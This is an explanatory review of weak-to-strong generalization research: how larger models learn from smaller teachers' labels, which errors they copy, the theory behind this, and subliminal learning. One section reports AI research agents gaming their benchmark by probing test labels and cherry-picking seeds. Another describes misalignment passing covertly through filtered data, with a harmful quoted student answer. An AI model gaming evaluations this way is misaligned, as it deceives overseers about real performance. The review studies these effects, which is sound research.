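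*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on student size. It trained larger OLMo2 and Qwen3 models on the answers that the smallest model in each family gave to multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. These teachers, OLMo2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, scored 43.1% and 52.6%. Unlike most such studies, the paper also reports each student's accuracy before training. The table gives accuracy in percent and PGR calculated with the formula above. The last column shows how much of the improvement from true labels the student also got from the teacher's labels, measured from the student's accuracy before training instead of the teacher's accuracy.

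| Student | Before training | With teacher's labels | With true labels | PGR | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85.3% | 48.3% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 82.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 92.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 95.7% | 82.3% |
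| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 97.1% | 86.8% |

Every student was far better than its teacher before training started. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student has a PGR of 83%, but it had nearly all of that before training. Training on the teacher's labels added less than one point, while training on true labels added more than seven. On the measure in the last column, the larger OLMo2 student did much worse than the smaller one, and the Qwen3 students show no steady trend with size.

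Some of the improvement probably depends little on the content of the labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained each teacher on its own answers, the OLMo2 teacher rose from 43.1% to 49.0% and the Qwen3 teacher from 52.6% to 59.2%. Each gained at least as many points as any larger student in its family. Training on its own answers can get a model used to the format of the questions, even though it can't teach the model new facts.

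They then trained a small network to predict which of the teacher's answers were right from its internal activations, and kept only the answers it rated most likely to be right. Trained on these, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. For the Qwen3 teacher, about 98% of the answers kept were correct, so after this filtering the student was learning from very few wrong labels.

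In chess, the same selection took the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student past its supposed ceiling. It solved 44.1% of puzzles, against 39.9% when trained on true labels. Most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The ceiling run used puzzles picked at random, and when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student on the official best moves for the selected puzzles, it solved 43.6%. A PGR above 1 may therefore mean only that the ceiling run had a worse set of examples.

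### Teachers that make different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that it matters which teacher wrote the labels, even when the labels are about equally accurate. Across 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models in which the student was larger than the teacher, students gained more on the tasks where their answers differed more from the teacher's. If labels mainly drew out what the student already knows, the choice of teacher shouldn't matter much.

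Simple agreement is a poor measure of this difference, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the agreement they observe, c_obs, with the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated, c_exp:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and they share many more mistakes than chance would produce. (The full measure also takes account of the probabilities the models give to each answer.)

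Goel and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that students also learn things from the teacher that they did not know. But the pattern is a correlation across tasks, and something else about those tasks could produce it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, so if their interpretation is right, small teachers may become less useful over time.

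### Learning to reason from a weaker model

A worked solution gives a student more to learn from than a yes-or-no label. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 32 billion parameters on long solutions to mathematics problems, written by teachers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the students, the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. As the ceiling, they used the same student after reinforcement learning of its own.

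The weakest teacher made its student worse. On the MATH benchmark, the 0.5-billion teacher scored 32.2% and the 7-billion student 60.2% before training. After training on all of the teacher's solutions, right and wrong, the student scored 52.0%. It also lost ground on two other mathematics benchmarks, though it improved on a fourth. The ceiling on MATH was 80.2%, so the usual formula gives

$$\frac{52.0 - 32.2}{80.2 - 32.2} \approx 0.41$$

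By this measure the training closed 41% of the gap, although the developer would have done better to leave the student alone.

Training only on the solutions with correct final answers raised the student's score to 69.2%, whereas training on all of them had lowered it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student reached 71.2% when trained on all the solutions and 79.0% when trained only on the correct ones, which was almost as good as reinforcement learning. The teacher itself scored 59.0%, slightly less than the student did before training.

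The student improved even when the teacher's answers were wrong. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7-billion student scored 30.7% before training, 50.8% after training on only the 1.5-billion teacher's correct solutions, and 43.8% after training on only its wrong ones. On MATH, a 32-billion teacher that had not been through reinforcement learning produced a worse student than the 1.5-billion teacher that had (67.2% against 71.2%). The student seems to have learned mainly how to work through a problem at length, and to have supplied much of the mathematics itself. The 0.5-billion teacher's student shows that there is a limit to this.

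Bansal and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model learned more from a 9-billion model's solutions than from its own. They were asking which solutions are worth the compute. Trained on three solutions per problem from the small model, the student did 5.8% better on MATH, in relative terms, than when trained on one per problem from the large model. With thirty solutions against ten, the advantage was 4.3%. On GSM-8K, a set of easier problems, the advantages were only 1.2% and 1.5%.

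The advantage came from quantity and variety. For the same compute, the small model produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per MATH problem at the lower budget, and 125% more at the higher one. When Bansal and colleagues took just one solution per problem from each model, students trained on the small model's data did worse than those trained on the larger model's.

Checking solutions against an answer key, as the researchers did, can't catch wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. They read 50 solutions from each model by hand and found this fault 7% more often in the small model's solutions on MATH, and 2% more often on GSM-8K. Fifty solutions are too few to measure such a difference precisely, but ratings of 500 solutions by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same trend. The students didn't seem to inherit the fault. In Gemini's ratings, those trained on the small model's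 solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than those trained on the large model's. Gemini can miss bad reasoning too, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

On Functional MATH, a reworked version of the benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter student's advantage nearly disappeared. The advantage also depended on checking the solutions against an answer key. Without that check, more than 65% of both Gemma2 models' solutions were wrong, and students trained on the large model's data did slightly better. But when two Gemini models were compared, the cheaper one was still the better teacher without the check. Google hasn't published the sizes of the Gemini models, so this result can't count as evidence about a small teacher and a larger student.

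### Handing the problem to AI agents

In 2026, Anthropic used its own models to research weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, much like the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students had done so badly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000.

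One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, shows that a student may need very little from its teacher. Without using any labels, it searches the student's internal activations for a pattern that separates the better answers from the worse. The search doesn't identify which group is better, so the method chooses the assignment that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. The student then trains mostly on examples where this pattern and the teacher's label agree. Further training favours versions of the student that are confident and prefer the same answer when the order of the two is swapped.

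The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the score each time, so they were also tuning on the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score moved. Wen and colleagues patched such loopholes, but the agents found new ones.

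New tasks are a better test. The best method also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only for mathematics. The near-perfect result has so far been shown only in a student with 4 billion parameters. The team also tried one of the agents' top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out Sonnet 4's own judgements well enough.

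### Errors that an average hides

PGR is calculated from average scores, so even a PGR near 1 leaves room for a student to copy one kind of mistake completely. Imagine a test of 1,000 film reviews, ten of them sarcastic. The teacher judges 700 correctly and gets every sarcastic one wrong. The same large model, trained on true labels, judges 900 correctly, including all ten. If the student copies the teacher on the sarcastic reviews and matches the ceiling on the rest, it gets 890 right:

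$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{890 - 700}{900 - 700} = 0.95$$

The student's PGR on sarcastic reviews is zero, but nobody will notice without scoring those reviews separately. A student that made ten extra mistakes at random would have the same overall PGR.

Students copy some of their teachers' mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' plain training runs, the student often agreed with the teacher on more test items than the teacher had got right, so the student must have repeated some of the teacher's errors. These errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak teachers and the data they label often contain misleading patterns tied to demographic group, while most research on weak-to-strong generalization assumes clean data. If a group makes up 1% of the test, a student could be wrong about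 every member and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

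## Which of the teacher's errors are copied, and which are corrected?

Suppose a teacher sorts 1,000 emails into spam and harmless mail and gets 200 of them wrong. Half of these errors have no pattern. The other half are harmless emails with attachments, because the teacher marks every email with an attachment as spam. A larger student trains on many other emails that the teacher has labelled, then sorts these 1,000.

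As in the earlier example of misheard numbers, the student learns the pattern but not the noise. It corrects the teacher's 100 patternless errors and repeats the other 100. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with the teacher's 80%, but it still sends every harmless email with an attachment to the spam folder.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of a student's errors come from its teacher. To count them, one also needs their agreement, the share of items on which student and teacher give the same answer. If a task has only two possible answers, t is the teacher's accuracy, s the student's and g their agreement, then the share of items on which the student repeats an error is

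$$c = \frac{1 + g - s - t}{2}$$

Here the student and teacher agree on 900 emails, so c = (1 + 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, or 100 emails. The formula gives the number of copied errors but not what they have in common.

### The part of an error that the student can express

The example assumes that a student learns every pattern and no noise. Real students copy some of each, depending on what they can represent. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) made this precise for tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's grade.

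Treat each model as a function that gives a prediction for every input. Define the product of two functions as the average of f(x)g(x) over all inputs, and write it ⟨f, g⟩. The squared distance between two functions is then their average squared difference:

$$\lVert f-g\rVert^2 = \langle f-g,\, f-g\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

Let F be the true function, T the teacher and S the student after training. Training can turn the student into any function in some set V. The derivation needs three assumptions:

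- F is in V, so the student could in principle get everything right
- V is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in V is also in V
- training finds the function in V that is closest to the teacher.

The teacher's error, T − F, is the sum of T − S and S − F. Its square is therefore

$$\lVert T-F\rVert^2 = \lVert T-S\rVert^2 + \lVert S-F\rVert^2 + 2\langle T-S,\, S-F\rangle$$

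It remains to show that the last term can't be negative. Move the student a fraction u of the way towards the truth, to S + u(F − S). Because V is convex, this function is also in V, and so it can't be closer to the teacher than S is:

$$\lVert T-S-u(F-S)\rVert^2 \ge \lVert T-S\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out the left side, cancelling and dividing by u gives

$$2\langle T-S,\, S-F\rangle + u\lVert F-S\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

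This holds for every u between 0 and 1, however small, so the product ⟨T − S, S − F⟩ is at least zero. Dropping it from the earlier equation leaves the result:

$$\lVert S-F\rVert^2 \le \lVert T-F\rVert^2 - \lVert T-S\rVert^2$$

Under these assumptions, the student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the squared distance between student and teacher, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The larger the misfit, the larger the student's guaranteed improvement over its teacher.

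In the linear case, the student can only adjust the weights on a fixed list of features, so V is a flat space. Suppose the teacher's error has a part a that lies within this space, with length 3, and a part b at right angles to it, with length 4. The teacher's squared error is then 3² + 4² = 25. The closest the student can get to the teacher is F + a, so it copies a and corrects b. Its squared error is 9, the misfit is 16, and the two sides of the inequality are equal (25 − 16 = 9).

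The student inherits all of a, the part of the teacher's error that it can express, and none of b. If the teacher adds half a grade to every long essay, and length is among the student's features, the student will add the same half grade. The improvement from 25 to 9 comes entirely from removing b, the errors the student could not copy.

Flexibility alone therefore doesn't protect a student. If V grew to include b, the student would match the teacher perfectly and its squared error would return to 25. In this theory, a good student has features that make the truth easy to express but not the teacher's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues think of large pretrained models as strong in this sense because of what those models have already learned to represent.

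Researchers tested the prediction on several small-to-large pairs. In one, a 12-layer language model for molecules learned properties such as solubility from two-layer teachers. In another, a BERT model with 110 million parameters learned to grade essays by learners of English from smaller versions of BERT. The student's gain over its teacher closely tracked the misfit between the two. In the molecule tests, the researchers trained only a final linear layer, and for a linear student the geometry guarantees that gain and misfit match exactly whenever the student can represent the truth. The tests therefore mainly show that the students could nearly represent the truth on these datasets.

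The inequality also suggests choosing the teacher whose error minus the misfit is smallest. Measuring the teacher's error requires a few true labels. This method picked the best student on two of the three molecule datasets. On the third, it picked a student with a squared error of 5.0 when another had 3.8. For some teachers the difference was negative, which a squared error can't be, so the terms that the simple formula leaves out must have been large.

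Each of the assumptions can fail:

- **The truth may be out of reach.** If even the best function in V has some error, the guarantee weakens by an amount that grows with the square root of that error. Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles of their models, so that the weaker one became the student. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost.
- **V may not be convex.** Fine-tuning all of a network's parameters doesn't give a convex set. The pattern did hold in three small tests with non-convex sets.
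- **Training may stop before it finds the closest match.** Developers usually train on a limited number of labels for a short time.
- **The task may not be to predict a number.** The theorem doesn't cover classification, where disagreeing with the teacher can do harm. A student that departs from an 80%-accurate teacher on 10% of the items might do so only where the teacher was right, and would end up at 70%.

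### Errors with correct labels nearby

Classification needs a different argument, because a student that outputs categories can't move a little way towards the truth. The argument in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relies on each item's neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose the teacher mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. If the student tends to give paraphrases the same answer, copying the error would make it disagree with many correct labels, so its training loss is lower if it ignores the error. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

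The argument needs enough links between rightly and wrongly labelled items. Take any sizeable group of the correctly labelled items in a class. Lang and colleagues require its neighbours to make up at least c times as large a share of the wrongly labelled ones, and call this property expansion. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that doesn't disagree with its teacher too often, their bound is

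$$\text{student's error rate} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where α is the teacher's error rate on that class and d is the share of items on which student and teacher disagree. With made-up values of α = 0.20, d = 0.15 and c = 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 11% of items. With no links at all (c = 0) the bound is 35%, which is simply the teacher's errors plus the disagreements.

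Whether the student corrects an error depends on how the teacher labelled similar items. A mislabelled item is easy to correct when its neighbours are labelled correctly. But if the teacher is wrong about a whole region, such as every email with an attachment, most neighbours of a mislabelled item carry the same wrong label. The student can then learn to label the whole region consistently but wrongly.

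Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a word-counting rule as an extremely weak teacher. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that took its features from a pretrained language model.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
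|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error rate, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews and, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference. But the experiment used one dataset and one kind of student, and the researchers could only estimate the expansion, partly by asking GPT-4 to write suitable paraphrases.

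The student's features mattered as much as the teacher's labels. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", copy the teacher exactly and learn nothing else. As in the linear case, although the mathematics is different, the student corrects an error when its representation of the input makes that error hard to copy.

The same argument explains how a student can answer questions that its teacher skipped, which Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. On reviews that the two-word rule couldn't label, the student was wrong on at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

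Training on easy examples can improve a model's performance on harder ones, but only up to a point. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, as if a teacher had labelled those perfectly and skipped the difficult ones. When the training puzzles were rated at most 900 or 1,200 for difficulty, the models usually improved on puzzles well above the cut-off, often up to 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, they did worse than before fine-tuning. A developer who keeps only the items on which a small teacher is reliable may run into the same problem, because those items are likely to be the easy ones.

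### What the student adds of its own

In both theories, the student corrects an error because something prevents it from fitting the teacher's labels exactly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three ways this can happen. It uses proofs and simulations of simple models and does not test real language models.

A student can correct some of its teacher's errors through regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages a model from fitting noise. A linear teacher that learned from noisy data with too small a penalty will have fitted some of the noise, so some of its parameters are too large or point in the wrong direction. Given enough examples, a linear student with the same features and no penalty would recover the teacher's parameters exactly and copy every error. A student with its own penalty shrinks those parameters and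 can be more accurate than the teacher.

In this model, the best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance multiplied by the number of inputs and divided by the number of training examples. In one of the simulations, with 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never beat the teacher. A teacher with too large a penalty makes predictions that are systematically too close to zero, and this student can only shrink them further.

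The teacher and student have the same number of parameters here, so size doesn't explain the improvement. This also suggests that some of the gains in real experiments may come from correcting the errors of a badly trained teacher, which a developer could also do by training the teacher better.

A student can improve on even an optimally tuned teacher if its penalty suits the task. Suppose pretraining has given the student a rough estimate of which combination of inputs matters. Its penalty can then be light on that combination and heavy on all others, so it keeps the useful part of the teacher's labels and discards much of the rest. In the simulations, a student with a good estimate beat an optimally tuned teacher at some settings of the penalty, but one with a poor estimate never did.

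Finally, teacher and student may know different things. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes vocabulary and grammar, which are simple but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is difficult but useful everywhere. A small teacher can learn the vocabulary from its training data but not the reasoning. A student that learned to reason in pretraining can learn the vocabulary from the teacher's labels and use its own reasoning.

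The proof covers two-layer networks trained for a single step. After that step, the student has partly learned the easy component and still has the difficult one. Much longer training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget what the teacher never learned, according to the same paper. This may have happened to some students in Burns and colleagues' experiments, which got worse at chess after training on weak teachers' moves.

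### Experiments with planted errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters in practice with two experiments that kept the number of errors fixed and changed only which examples were mislabeled.

For the simpler one they ran a set of science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features. The teachers were linear classifiers that used only the first k features, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of them. Such a student can copy its teacher exactly, by ignoring the extra features. The researchers trained each teacher on 10,000 questions with true answers and had it label another 13,000 for the student. They compared three kinds of labels:

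- **Labels from the limited teacher.** The student improved very little on its teacher. It agreed with the teacher on many more items than the teacher had got right, so it was copying errors.
- **True labels with random flips**, as many as the teacher had errors. The student became far more accurate than the labels.
- **Labels from a teacher with 300 features, with random flips added.** The student ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature teacher had been before the flips.

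The last result reproduces the email example almost exactly. The student removed the noise and kept the errors that followed a pattern, and its result matched what those two effects together would produce. The linear theory also predicts this for a student that can express everything its teacher does. The experiment isolates the effect of being able to copy the teacher. It doesn't compare a small model with a large one, since both classifiers read the same model's features.

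In the other experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on several of their language tasks. They took the true labels and flipped enough to match a weak teacher's error rate. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random items, the longest items, those on which the ceiling model (the same student trained on true labels) was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently right. Results varied widely between versions, although every set of labels was equally accurate.

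The versions also differed in how the student changed during training. With randomly flipped labels, the student often kept improving throughout. When the longest items had the wrong labels, it learned the errors quickly. With labels from a real weak model, it often improved for a while and then began to learn the teacher's errors. Real teachers' errors therefore seem to be harder to copy than errors that follow a simple rule, but easier to copy than random ones.

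In ordinary training runs, this second phase can start early. On the reward-modelling task, students much larger than their teachers often reached their best accuracy before they had seen every example once, then got worse. Burns and colleagues measured the loss by stopping each run at its most accurate point, which they needed true labels to find. Stopping there raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without true labels can't find that point as easily. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on other data lost about 10 of those 15 points.

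A student that is able to reproduce its teacher's outputs would copy the teacher completely, including its errors, if it had unlimited labels and training. Real students train briefly on a limited number of labels, and they apparently learn the patterns in the labels that fit the task before they learn the teacher's errors. If so, part of the correction in published experiments depends on the training being short.

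The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own confident answers, works mainly by reducing copied errors. Students trained with it agreed with their teachers much less, and most of the drop came from items the teacher got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it was trained on. The loss helped little when the teacher's answer appeared in every prompt, with an average share of the gap recovered of 0.046 and an uncertainty of 0.108.

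### Errors on one side only

Training on the teacher's labels is unlikely to correct an error that the student already shares. If both models classify whales as fish, the label matches what the student would have predicted anyway. If only the teacher makes this error, the student's tendency to classify whales correctly gives it some resistance to copying the mistake. If only the student makes it, the teacher's label can help correct it.

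Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. Their four teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and their three students 7 to 9 billion. The correlation between a pair's similarity before training, measured by κ, and the student's later gain was −0.85. Much of this correlation arises because students gain more from teachers that are more accurate than they are. After allowing for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity therefore matters, but it accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation (0.35² ≈ 0.12) and is far from the main factor in how much a student gains.

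In this study, the students scored 75.1% before training and their fine-tuned teachers 79.2%, averaged over all pairs and tasks. The students scored 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels, and 86.3% when trained on true labels instead. Goel and colleagues then looked separately at the test items on which only one of two models was right.

- **The teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right.** The student gave the right answer on 71.9% of these items. Since the tasks have two possible answers, it repeated the teacher's error on the other 28.1%.
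- **The teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong.** The student gave the right answer on 42.2% of these items.

The first figure directly measures how often larger students copy the errors of small teachers. The student copied more than a quarter of the errors it was able to avoid. The training included the confidence loss, and without it the student would probably have copied more.

Goel and colleagues go too far in attributing the 42.2% to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. They reason that the ceiling model had drawn as much as it could from the student's own knowledge and still failed on those items. But two training runs of the same model never make exactly the same mistakes, and one run will sometimes get a borderline item right by luck where another got it wrong, with no help from a teacher. Measuring how much of the 42.2% is luck would require training a second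 ceiling model on true labels with a different random seed and scoring it on the same items. Some transfer is still likely, because similarity predicts the gain.

If it is real, the usual ceiling is too low. A student that was right whenever its teacher or the ceiling model was right would score 89.2%, about three points above the ceiling.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with this, because it found that a student learned most from a source like itself. The training data was text that models had written without any prompt, and it contained no labels or answers. The student, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, improved most when trained on its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same series, and then text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe. Text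 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model came last and often did harm.

None of these sources was smaller than the student. In the one small-to-large test, the Llama model trained on text from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the benchmarks where the Llama model's own text helped, the Qwen text did no better, and it did worse on two of them, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. So the value of the Qwen text depended on which model trained on it.

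Neither the text's resemblance to benchmark questions nor its predictability explained the student's improvement. Text that resembled a mathematics benchmark's questions helped no more on that benchmark than text that didn't. At one sampling setting, the Qwen student's own text and the Llama text were almost equally hard for it to predict (an average loss of 9.10 and 9.01 per token), yet only one of them improved its performance on reasoning tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text from a related model strengthens abilities the student already has, but they didn't test this mechanism directly.

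The two findings can both be true. A label answers a question, so a teacher that has learned something different can use it to supply information the student lacks. Text written without a prompt doesn't answer a question, and it mostly brings out what the student has already learned. It may therefore help to use a teacher with a similar style and training to the student's but different mistakes. This is a guess, because Alemohammad and colleagues didn't measure how far their models' mistakes overlap. In both studies, though, a developer would have had to consider the student to judge the data fully.

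### Misleading cues

Some of the most easily copied errors come from a cue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't cause it. Cows tend to stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can score well by using the background, but it fails on the minority of pictures that show a cow on sand. A larger student can detect the background at least as well as its teacher, so it can make the same error.

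*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyses this case in a linear model. The teacher's features mix the animal with its background, while the student's features partly separate them. The outcome depends on the share of unusual pictures, both in the data with true labels used to train the teacher and in the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels for the student.

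If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough labels, and it gains more when the two models represent the background differently. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding about differing mistakes. If the shares are unequal, the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the gap between the shares grows, whichever is larger.

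Suppose 5% of the teacher's training pictures were unusual, and the developer, hoping to make the student fairer, collects new pictures of which half are unusual. If the old teacher labels them, half of its labels will be for the kind of picture it learned least about. This mismatch between the teacher's training pictures and the student's can eliminate the student's advantage, even though the new collection is better balanced. The new pictures would help more if people labelled some of them, or if the teacher first trained on a similar mix.

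The paper also tests a remedy on image benchmarks with ten pairs of models. After ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the student trains again on only the examples it is most confident about, using a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This doesn't require anyone to mark which pictures are unusual, and it consistently improved on ordinary training when the two shares were far apart. The remedy relies on the student being less confident where it has copied the teacher's errors. A student that had fully learned the background rule would be just as confident about a cow on sand, so training again on its confident answers would leave the error in place.

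## Can labels carry traits that nobody can see in them?

The errors described so far, such as harmless emails marked as spam, were visible in the data. But a student can also pick up a trait of its teacher from labels that contain no mistakes and have nothing to do with the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in July 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They

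1. gave a model an instruction such as "You love owls", which made it the teacher
2. had it continue lists of random numbers
3. threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format
4. fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction, and asked for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the control data as coming from the same model without any preference. If training on numbers were enough to change a model's favourite animal, the control numbers would have changed it too.

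Code and worked mathematics solutions also carried the trait. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a teacher until it gave harmful answers on many subjects, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became harmful. One student's answer, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, became the headline of a Live Science article by Hughes (2026).

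Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but patchy in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, where it appeared for only four animals. It also largely depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. A later experiment showed the same limit for a skill instead of a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then answered ordinary instructions that involved no counting. A copy of the original model trained on those answers got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

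The original experiments used a teacher and student of the same size, usually two copies of one model. Whether the results apply to a small teacher and a larger student depends on why the effect occurs.

### Faithful paraphrases

Few developers train a model on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify things. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words linked to the animal.

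Students trained on the dolphin teacher's paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The same comparison showed a gain of 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The 3.6-point gain for owls could be due to chance.

Then the teachers paraphrased insults to the animals they preferred, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer the animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect. A second check of the filtered data found that seven of the dolphin paraphrases it covered (0.3%) softened or reversed the insult, which is probably too few to matter.

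A reader who compared each paraphrase with its original would have approved almost all of the paraphrases, because the trait was in the choice among equally faithful wordings.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a network small enough to analyse. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They describe a network with two hidden layers and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no meaning.

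The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits in the usual way, and its training doesn't use its three spare outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that these outputs still change because all the outputs are computed from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise.

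*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports that the student classifies real handwritten digits substantially better than chance, even though it never sees a digit or a digit's label during training.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation explains how noise can teach digits. Let θ₀ be the parameters from which both models start, and let D be the change that training made to the teacher, so that the teacher's parameters are θ₀ + D. For a given input, let f(θ) be the list of the model's outputs, and let J be its Jacobian at θ₀, the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. If D is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

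$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + JD$$

The student starts at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JD. Suppose it takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference. The gradient of that loss is −JᵀJD, and the step goes the opposite way, scaled by a learning rate η:

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J D$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with D:

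$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^{\top} J^{\top} J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. This argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are, so it holds for digits, noise and lists of numbers.

Now suppose the teacher made its change by taking one small step of size ε down some loss L, such as a loss that falls as the model favours owls. Then D = −ε∇L(θ₀), and the student's step changes its own value of L by about

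$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student gets slightly better at the teacher's task, or at worst stays the same, without having trained on it.

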